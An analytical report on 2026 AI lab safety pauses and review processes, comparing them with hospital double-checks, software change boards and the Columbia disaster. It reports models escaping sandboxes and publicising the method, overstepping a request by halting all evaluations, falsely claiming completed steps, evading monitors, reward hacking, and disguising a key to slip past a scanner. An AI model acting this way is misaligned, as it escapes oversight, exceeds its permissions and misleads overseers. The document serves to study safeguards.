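In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because of a growing backlog and the accidental grading of models' reasoning. According to Anthropic, the teams responsible for quality and monitoring used the freeze to rebuild the review process and the software behind the environments, and every environment and reward now has to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them, which probably left them less time to build new ones for after the freeze.

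During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. Some allowed reward hacking, and others had broken tasks or faulty settings. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass certification again before it could enter another training run.

Certifying repaired environments can take up much of a freeze. If a company flags 200 of its 2,000 environments, reviewers who check 50 a week need four weeks to certify the repaired ones before they start on the backlog. Anthropic has not published its own numbers.

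The 10% figure shows that many faulty environments had passed the earlier checks. It doesn't show how many faults remained or how much harm the faulty environments did, since a broken task might waste computing time while a hackable one teaches a model to cheat. Anthropic says its detection still misses some flawed environments, and in August it was still tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

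A freeze also makes faults easier to trace. When dozens of people are editing environments, a test that passes on Monday can fail on Friday because of something changed in between. During a freeze, an engineer who makes one repair and sees the fault disappear has good evidence that the repair worked, because nothing else was changing.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in the same month as the freeze and Opus 4.8 six weeks later. A company can therefore freeze one part of its work and keep its release dates, at least for a month. But repairing environments doesn't help a model that has already finished its reinforcement learning.

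Anthropic suspects, plausibly, that its heavy investment in quality control prevented more severe incidents. But the company froze everything at once and changed its software and review process during the same month, so nobody can separate the effects of the freeze from those of the new checks. None of the company pauses described here had a comparison group. A company could learn more by freezing half of its teams one month and the other half the next, then comparing the faults in their later environments.

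### The rush before a freeze

People who know a freeze is coming may hurry to get their work in first. In *Release Stabilization on Linux and Chrome*, Rahman and Rigby (2015) studied the period before a software release when developers concentrate on fixing problems. They found a rush of work just before this period, even though both projects released new versions quickly and regularly. Short waits between releases therefore don't seem to remove the temptation to push in unfinished work.

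Small teams controlled the stabilization, and the developers who wrote the changes did little of the rework. A developer who rushes in a change before the deadline may therefore leave a colleague to fix it and never learn what was wrong. Anthropic asked environment owners to fix their own environments, which should teach them more.

Chromium's *Release process* describes how the open-source project behind Chrome prepares a release without stopping other development. Developers keep working on the main version of the code after the project splits off a copy for release. In that copy, they switch off any experimental feature that isn't ready, and it can be considered again six weeks later. Training teams could do something similar by fixing the list of environments for one training run while others continue to build for the next. They would have to remove doubtful environments before the run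 began, because removing one later wouldn't undo what the model had already learned from it.

A rush to submit environments before a freeze adds to the work the freeze is supposed to clear. If 80 environments arrive in the last week instead of the usual 55, reviewers who can check 50 a week need an extra half-week. A company could avoid this by freezing without notice, though that might interrupt urgent repairs. It could also let in only the environments that had passed review before it announced the freeze, so nobody would gain by hurrying.

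### One day with Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour hold before the model could act as an agent in internal tools such as Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic explains in the system card that the model's abilities had grown a great deal during training, and that the company wanted to reduce the risk of a model with bad intentions acting against Anthropic from inside its systems.

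During the hold, only a small testing group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick sets of tests in parallel. They replayed a week of requests that staff had made to coding agents, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. They also checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and repeated an automated audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognizing a test. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation based on these tests before they lifted the hold.

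The testers found no evidence of consistent bad goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal the weights or the keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without a monitor flagging it, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes claimed to have done steps it had not, or knowingly submitted wrong proofs of difficult mathematical results.

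The most worrying behavior appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped all similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In a separate test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from an isolated computer, called a sandbox, and send a message to the researcher running the test. It succeeded, and the researcher found out through an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

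Anthropic gives several reasons why the hold missed such behavior. Its automated tester did a poor job of imitating very long working sessions, and many of the worst actions were rare. Because only a few people could use the model, it was given fewer kinds of work than it would be in ordinary use, and the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version, so that problems with the tests would not use up the time.

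A longer hold would have helped with some of this. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering its tracks in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. If testers could produce 100,000 realistic transcripts a day, a one-day hold would have at most a 10% chance of including such a case, and a seven-day hold at most 50%. A one-day hold also can't show how a model behaves on the third day of a task. But a longer hold would not help much if the tests remained unlike real work.

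Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that testing before use is necessary but can't be the main way to control a model. They want companies to extend access in stages, monitor models in use and periodically renew the permission to use them. These measures work well against rare failures that appear over long periods, but less well against the danger that led Anthropic to introduce the hold. A model willing to act against the company could steal its own weights on its first day of monitored use, perhaps before anyone read the alert. A one-day hold is a precaution against this that adds little delay, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof that the model is safe.

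Anthropic considered the hold worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. The table of contents in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists no section on such a hold. This is weak evidence that the company dropped it, since a step may no longer get its own section once it becomes routine. The card does describe monitored pilot use inside the company.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

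OpenAI's pause in 2026 followed real failures by a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it also often tried to get around restrictions where earlier models had given up.

In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the task's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and later used it. On another occasion, a scanner blocked the model from using an access key. The model split the key into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole key.

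OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that the model had trouble remembering instructions during long sessions and trained it to remember them better. The old safety controls had mostly checked one action at a time, so the company added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

To decide whether to restart, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing servers, for no good reason. A stricter judge might have rated this as more severe. OpenAI then restored limited access.

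A check based on real failures is a much more convincing reason to restart than the passing of two weeks. But a safeguard designed around certain failures will look good when tested on them again, and OpenAI's account does not mention holding any back for the final check. The model can also behave differently in each replay, so some of the improvement could be luck.

By July 20, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of improvement if serious attempts were already rare. If they had happened once every two weeks on average and nothing had improved, there would still be a 22% chance of three weeks without one.

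### Deciding when to restart

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training after the summer's incidents, in which their models gained access to other organizations' systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Anthropic's halt covered its higher-risk RL environments. During the halt, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from a test environment, and designed it so that training would not reward the model for evading detection.

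By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until an improved classifier was ready. Restarting in stages takes pressure off the reviewers, because if every environment had to wait for the slowest review, hundreds of colleagues would have a reason to want that environment approved.

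A pause also needs a condition for ending it. When Anthropic moved product engineers to security and related work in the spring, it paused most new product features and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. A fixed return date would have put the repairs under the same time pressure as a launch, and a team that was behind could have gone back with the work unfinished. A team eager to return may still interpret the criteria generously, so it helps if someone outside the team decides whether it has met them.

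A company may make sincere repairs during a pause and still resume training before it is safe. In September, OpenAI paused training a second time after its agents escaped from a sandbox again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security improvements made after the models' break-in at Hugging Face were not enough. OpenAI had therefore restarted too early, although it may not have had a test that could have shown this at the time.

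A freeze can also miss the part of the company where the problem lies. Anthropic's spring work covered its training environments and its own computer systems, but the company admits that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. Its July incidents happened in those evaluations. Freezing the training environments for six months would not have made an outside evaluator's misconfigured test any less dangerous.

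Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the halts were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable slowdowns, not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought that serious preventive controls still seemed missing. With a rule agreed in advance, nobody has to argue for a pause while colleagues are waiting to launch.

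OpenAI has introduced a small rule of this kind. Its new monitoring should alert safety and security staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes, and pause the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Running out of time stops the model, whereas a patent examiner who runs out of time usually has to grant the patent. The rule could still produce hasty judgments, because an engineer who needs two hours to understand a transcript has to guess or let the pause happen. If each pause leaves expensive computers idle, the engineer may well guess that the activity is harmless.

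### A second look at decisions made in a rush

A company can review its riskiest decisions a second time without stopping all its work. Cohen and colleagues, who found that drug approvals surge each December, proposed that regulators recheck only the drugs they approved in busy periods. Some of these drugs would go into a "holding tank" for another review before final approval, according to the Cato Institute's summary of the research.

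Their data give some support for concentrating on the busiest periods. Regulators approve especially many drugs in December when they have approved relatively few earlier in the year, and those drugs are associated with even more adverse effects.

Reviewing every December drug again could move the rush to January. December has about two and a half times as many approvals as an average month, so if a second review took as long as the first, January's work would be about three and a half times that of a normal month. Rechecking only a quarter of the December drugs would still add about 63%, so regulators would need shorter second reviews or a good way to choose which drugs to recheck.

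Cohen and colleagues also suggest requiring regulators to spread approvals more evenly over the year. That would avoid doing the work twice, but regulators might comply by rushing easy drugs through in October or keeping finished ones from patients until January.

A holding period may suit training environments better than drugs, because keeping a good environment out of a training run for a month usually reduces performance only slightly, whereas delaying a useful drug that long can harm patients. A company could record how many environments each reviewer approved per day, then recheck a sample from the busiest days before any of those environments entered training. If the sample contained no more faults than a sample from quiet days, the company could stop rechecking.

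## Second reviewers and the authority to stop

Rechecking a hurried decision helps only if the second reviewer notices what the first missed. If both tend to overlook the same faults, the second approval may not make the decision much safer.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of all faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If one reviewer's misses have no connection with the other's, the chance of this is m². If they tend to miss the same faults, their misses have a positive correlation, ρ, and the chance is higher:

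chance that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m(1 − m) is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability m, and ρ sets how much of that variance the two reviewers share. If ρ is 1, the formula gives m, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

| Reviewers | Each misses (m) | Correlation (ρ) | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with enough time | 20% | – | 20% |
| Two, fully independent | 20% | 0 | 4% |
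| Two, with similar blind spots | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Two, both short of time | 30% | 0.5 | 20% |
| Two, each relying on the other | 35% | 0.5 | 24% |

In this example, two hurried reviewers do about as well as one who has enough time, and two who each expect the other to catch any mistakes do worse.

Time pressure can raise ρ as well as m, because people with the same deadline will probably skip the same slow checks. Reviewers who work from the same summary can't notice what it leaves out. A second reviewer who already knows the first reviewer's verdict may look mainly for reasons to agree with it, and one who trusts the first reviewer completely may check very little.

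Some of the correlation between reviewers' misses comes from the faults themselves. Suppose a quarter of faults are so subtle that any reviewer misses them 65% of the time, while reviewers miss the rest only 5% of the time. The average miss rate is still 20%, but the correlation ρ is 0.42 even if the two reviewers never speak to each other, and 11% of faults get past both. A different kind of check, such as an automated test, could catch more of the subtle faults than a third person reading the same material.

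### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies of this practice that met their criteria, and rated three as good. Two of those three compared errors with and without a second check.

In a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses checked a dose, but the double checks were not randomly assigned. In a separate simulation, researchers planted two errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. Under a single-check rule, 9% noticed a wrong dose and 54% noticed a wrong drug. Under a double-check rule, the figures were 33% and 100%. However, only the double-check group handled insulin, and nurses may be more careful with insulin under either rule.

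The largest trial, in three Australian geriatric wards, covered 129,234 doses. Double-checking lowered the error rate from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand, so the second nurse apparently caught only about 29% of the mistakes that would have got past one nurse. An independent checker who missed 20% of mistakes would have lowered the rate to about 0.6. The estimate is rough because the trial relied partly on staff to report errors, and the error rate fell in every ward as the trial went on.

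Nurses often don't check each other's work independently, even when the rules require it. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, but the nurses did one for only 36, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse gave the other some of the information she was supposed to verify independently. There were 72 errors per hundred double-checked doses and 71 per hundred other doses, under a broad definition that included departures from hospital policy. After adjustment for other differences, the odds ratio for errors with double-checking was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so the observers could not tell whether these checks helped a little or did nothing.

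The nurses could choose whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines. The 416 they double-checked had 29 errors per hundred doses, compared with 37 for the rest. People may check more carefully when they have a reason for doubt, and less experienced nurses did ask for more of these checks. Nurses also asked more often when they weren't doing two things at once, so calmer conditions may explain part of the difference.

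Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which adds up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital. A busy ward will struggle to find that time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the second check, lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of an available colleague among the main barriers. Koyama and colleagues add that two checkers may each leave the responsibility to the other, and that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one.

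The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, agrees that good studies are scarce but still recommends selective use of independent checks. The Sydney results don't contradict this, since they include almost no independent checks. They suggest that a company that requires only a second signature will probably get the weaker, non-independent kind of check.

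### Distant boards and close colleagues

Software teams usually choose between review by a colleague and approval by someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board. Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that outside approval did not reduce failures. According to *Chapter 7: Management Practices for Software*, a reader's notes on their book *Accelerate*, outside approval was also associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes made no significant difference.

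DORA's *Accelerate: State of DevOps 2019*, a later survey report, found that organizations requiring formal outside approval for changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It again found no evidence that this approval reduced failures. DORA attributes the low performance to slow approvals, which lead teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. But these are survey correlations, and as DORA acknowledges, organizations often add approvals after something has gone wrong. Some of the low performers may have required approval because their software was already unreliable.

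Boards may also approve nearly everything. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how financial firms changed their technology in 2019. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), boards approved more than 90% of the major changes the regulator examined, and some had not rejected any. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident.

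A high approval rate could mean that most proposals were sound, or that teams prepared better because they expected scrutiny. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the FCA instead suspected boards of acting as "flight control". In that role, a board coordinates changes more than it checks them. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes, so the results are not an argument against oversight in general.

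The formula helps explain why a close colleague might catch more faults than a distant board. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of faults. A colleague who also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 12% undetected. A board member's errors might be independent of the first reviewer's, but if they barely understand the change, they could miss 70% of its faults, which leaves 14% undetected. An equally independent outsider who understood the change well enough to miss only 40% would leave 8%.

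The software company Split reports that Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommend peer review, such as code review within the team or pair programming, in which two people write code together. Such a pair will share many assumptions, so DORA's *Streamlining change approval* sensibly combines peer review with automated tests, which can catch mistakes that both people make.

### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

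In Anthropic's review of training environments, unlike in a hospital double check, a person judges only the environments that an automated monitor has flagged. The reviewer therefore can't catch faults the monitor missed, and if dismissing a flag puts the environment back into use, a wrong dismissal undoes a correct warning.

Suppose the monitor misses 20% of flawed environments and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 20% of the correct flags. The share of flawed environments that get through rises from 20% to 36%. If the reviewer instead checked every environment independently, also missing 20% of the flawed ones, and either the monitor or the reviewer could reject an environment, only 4% of the flawed ones would get through.

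Companies use people to judge flags because automated monitors raise false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 80 of these and 10% of the 900 sound ones. Of its 170 flags, 90 are false. A reviewer who has found several false alarms in a row will probably expect the next flag to be false too, especially with a long queue waiting.

Anthropic is tightening its rules for dismissals and expects the people who own the environments to help make the monitors more precise. In the example, if the monitor flagged 2% of sound environments instead of 10%, 18 of the 98 flags would be false alarms, and a reviewer would have much more reason to take each flag seriously. Owners know their environments best, but they may also want to get them into training, so someone else should probably make the final decision on a flag. That person could also recheck a random sample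 of dismissals without seeing the original reasons.

### What an AI reviewer adds

An AI reviewer can examine every environment, and it can work as thoroughly on the night before a launch as on any other night. It also has no colleagues waiting for it to finish. These are advantages over a second person on the same team, who usually has the same deadline as the first.

Shared training can reduce this independence. For example, Claude Mythos Preview added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. A reviewing model trained on the same reward might also count those disclaimers as honesty. A human reviewer could then be more useful than a second model, even if the human misses more faults. Suppose one model misses 10% of faults. Adding a closely related model that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two models' misses, leaves 7.3% of faults undetected,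 while adding a person who independently misses 30% leaves 3%.

Related models don't always share blind spots, at least for familiar kinds of cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, mentioned nearly all the code changes that Claude models had hidden from a grader. But that result is weak evidence about faults nobody has identified yet, and shared training matters most for those faults.

A company could measure the correlation by planting faults. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 200 planted faults. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about two faults. If they both miss 14, ρ is 0.67, and the second model adds little. The company should also vary what the reviewers receive, because a model that reads another model's explanation before examining its code is doing much the same check as the nurses in Sydney.

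Safeguards can fail together for a similar reason. After its July incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had also told Claude that there was no internet access, which was false because the configuration was wrong. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, because an instruction still applies when the configuration fails. It also wants testers to verify that the environment is sealed and to run a monitor that can end the test.

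### Critics without a veto

The Alignment Stress Testing team critiques Anthropic's reports on dangerous capabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also consulted outside experts, and the team commented again on the final version of the report.

A separate team whose job is to criticize has less reason to approve a report than a colleague who wants to finish it. But if the critics work mainly from the report, they can find weak arguments more easily than faults in the underlying tests. This limitation would have mattered for Opus 4.6, which had helped debug some of its own evaluation software. Giving the critics time to rerun a few important tests would make their review more independent.

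Outside reviewers are under less pressure to meet the launch date. Anthropic planned an independent review of its July incidents with the evaluator METR, and Redwood Research had already reviewed OpenAI's account of its accidental grading. But outside reviewers still depend on the company for evidence, so they can miss the same things as the staff who selected that evidence.

Even if all these reviewers are right, they may change nothing, because they only advise whoever makes the decision. When NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia, it had many people whose job was to look for danger.

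### Columbia and the countdown to Node 2

On January 16, 2003, 81.9 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined why managers had not treated the damage as an emergency.

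NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. The date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001, but delays used up the spare time. By late summer 2002, meeting it would have required ten flights in less than 16 months. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure. Staff said there was, and the board thought the evidence favored the staff.

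In October 2002, a piece of foam from another shuttle's tank hit one of its booster rockets. For the first time, managers did not classify a loss of foam from that part of the tank as an in-flight anomaly. They gave themselves until after the next launch to explain it, then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. Linda Ham, who led the management team for Columbia's mission, privately called the argument for flying with the foam problem "lousy", but she had not challenged it at the meeting where managers accepted it.

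The day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw the foam strike on film but couldn't see the damage. Over the next few days, NASA staff and contractors made three separate requests for military pictures of the wing. One manager telephoned the Defense Department, which started looking for suitable equipment, but Ham had the effort stopped. Two weeks into the flight, another manager accepted an offer of pictures, but only if taking them would not interfere with other work, and NASA never got any.

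NASA managers wanted the engineers to show that pictures of the shuttle Columbia were mandatory, but the engineers needed the pictures to show how serious the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that a safe organization would have asked for evidence that the shuttle was unharmed, and that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof". Hurried patent examiners grant too many applications because of a similar default, under which an application is granted unless the examiner shows why it should be refused.

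Information was also lost as it moved up the hierarchy. Engineers cut their briefing to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. The mission's managers got a three-minute version. At the bottom of one slide, the engineers noted that the foam was 640 times as large as the pieces in their test data (later analysis put it at 400 times). The official minutes of the managers' meeting left out the foam, so a second reviewer who relied on them would not have learned about the problem.

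The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded only that the Node 2 date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. There is direct evidence that the schedule was on their minds, since Ham's questions during the flight were mostly about what the foam meant for the next launch, which she was also helping to manage. But managers had grown used to foam damage over many years, and might have dismissed it even without a deadline.

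### An authority outside the schedule

NASA's safety staff were on several teams that discussed the foam, but they said little. They depended on the shuttle program for most of their money and lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they could either approve the program's work or argue in a meeting against people who had more information.

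The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, have sole power to waive technical standards, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Taking the first power away from program managers might have mattered most, because they had kept the October foam strike out of the more serious category.

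The board's examples included the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks launches for the US Air Force. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board credited the checks with reducing engineering errors, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their rockets and budgets, so the comparison can't show how much the checks contributed.

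Outside approval did no good in the software surveys, but the recommendation concerns a better-informed reviewer and a decision that is harder to reverse. The Aerospace Corporation has some 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and it follows a launch from the design stage, so it is much more like the outsider who misses 40% of faults than the one who misses 70%. NASA can't call a shuttle back in the first minute after launch, whereas a software team can often restore the old version. An AI company might therefore want an independent authority for releasing a model's weights or approving a powerful model for internal use, but leave changes to a system prompt to colleagues and automated tests.

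Creating such an authority won't help much if people are still afraid to bring it their doubts. NASA staff told the investigators that nobody there wanted to be the one to say "We can't make that date." Some observers of NASA's recovery later wrote, in a status report published by SpaceRef, that its leaders had focused on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before flying again and missed chances to fix the organization's deeper habits.

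### Who can block a launch

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together how much protection a model needs. The chief executive also answers for the company's revenue and release dates, so the arrangement lacks the separation between safety and schedule that the Columbia board wanted. It does make clear who is responsible. OpenAI names no one in its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, writing only that "we decided to launch the model".

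In that decision, as in NASA's, nobody had to show that the testers' unease was wrong. OpenAI has since promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

Keeping the promise could hold up many good updates. Suppose five of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. They will object to 23 updates, of which only four are bad. If each objection blocked an update permanently, OpenAI would lose 19 good updates to stop those four. If each objection instead delayed an update by three days while someone investigated it, the delays would total 69 days across the 100 updates. A power to delay is therefore much easier to use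 than a power to cancel, and someone with only a vague worry is more likely to use it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has used its new power. The company's best-known delays do not show that it has. It slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability, but dangerous abilities were already a reason to block a launch before the promise. In 2026 it paused staff use of the long-running model because of bad behavior, but that pause did not block a launch.

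The public might never learn of a successful block, since customers would never see the update. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing how many launches it has delayed on testers' judgment alone, who made each decision, and what the extra tests found.
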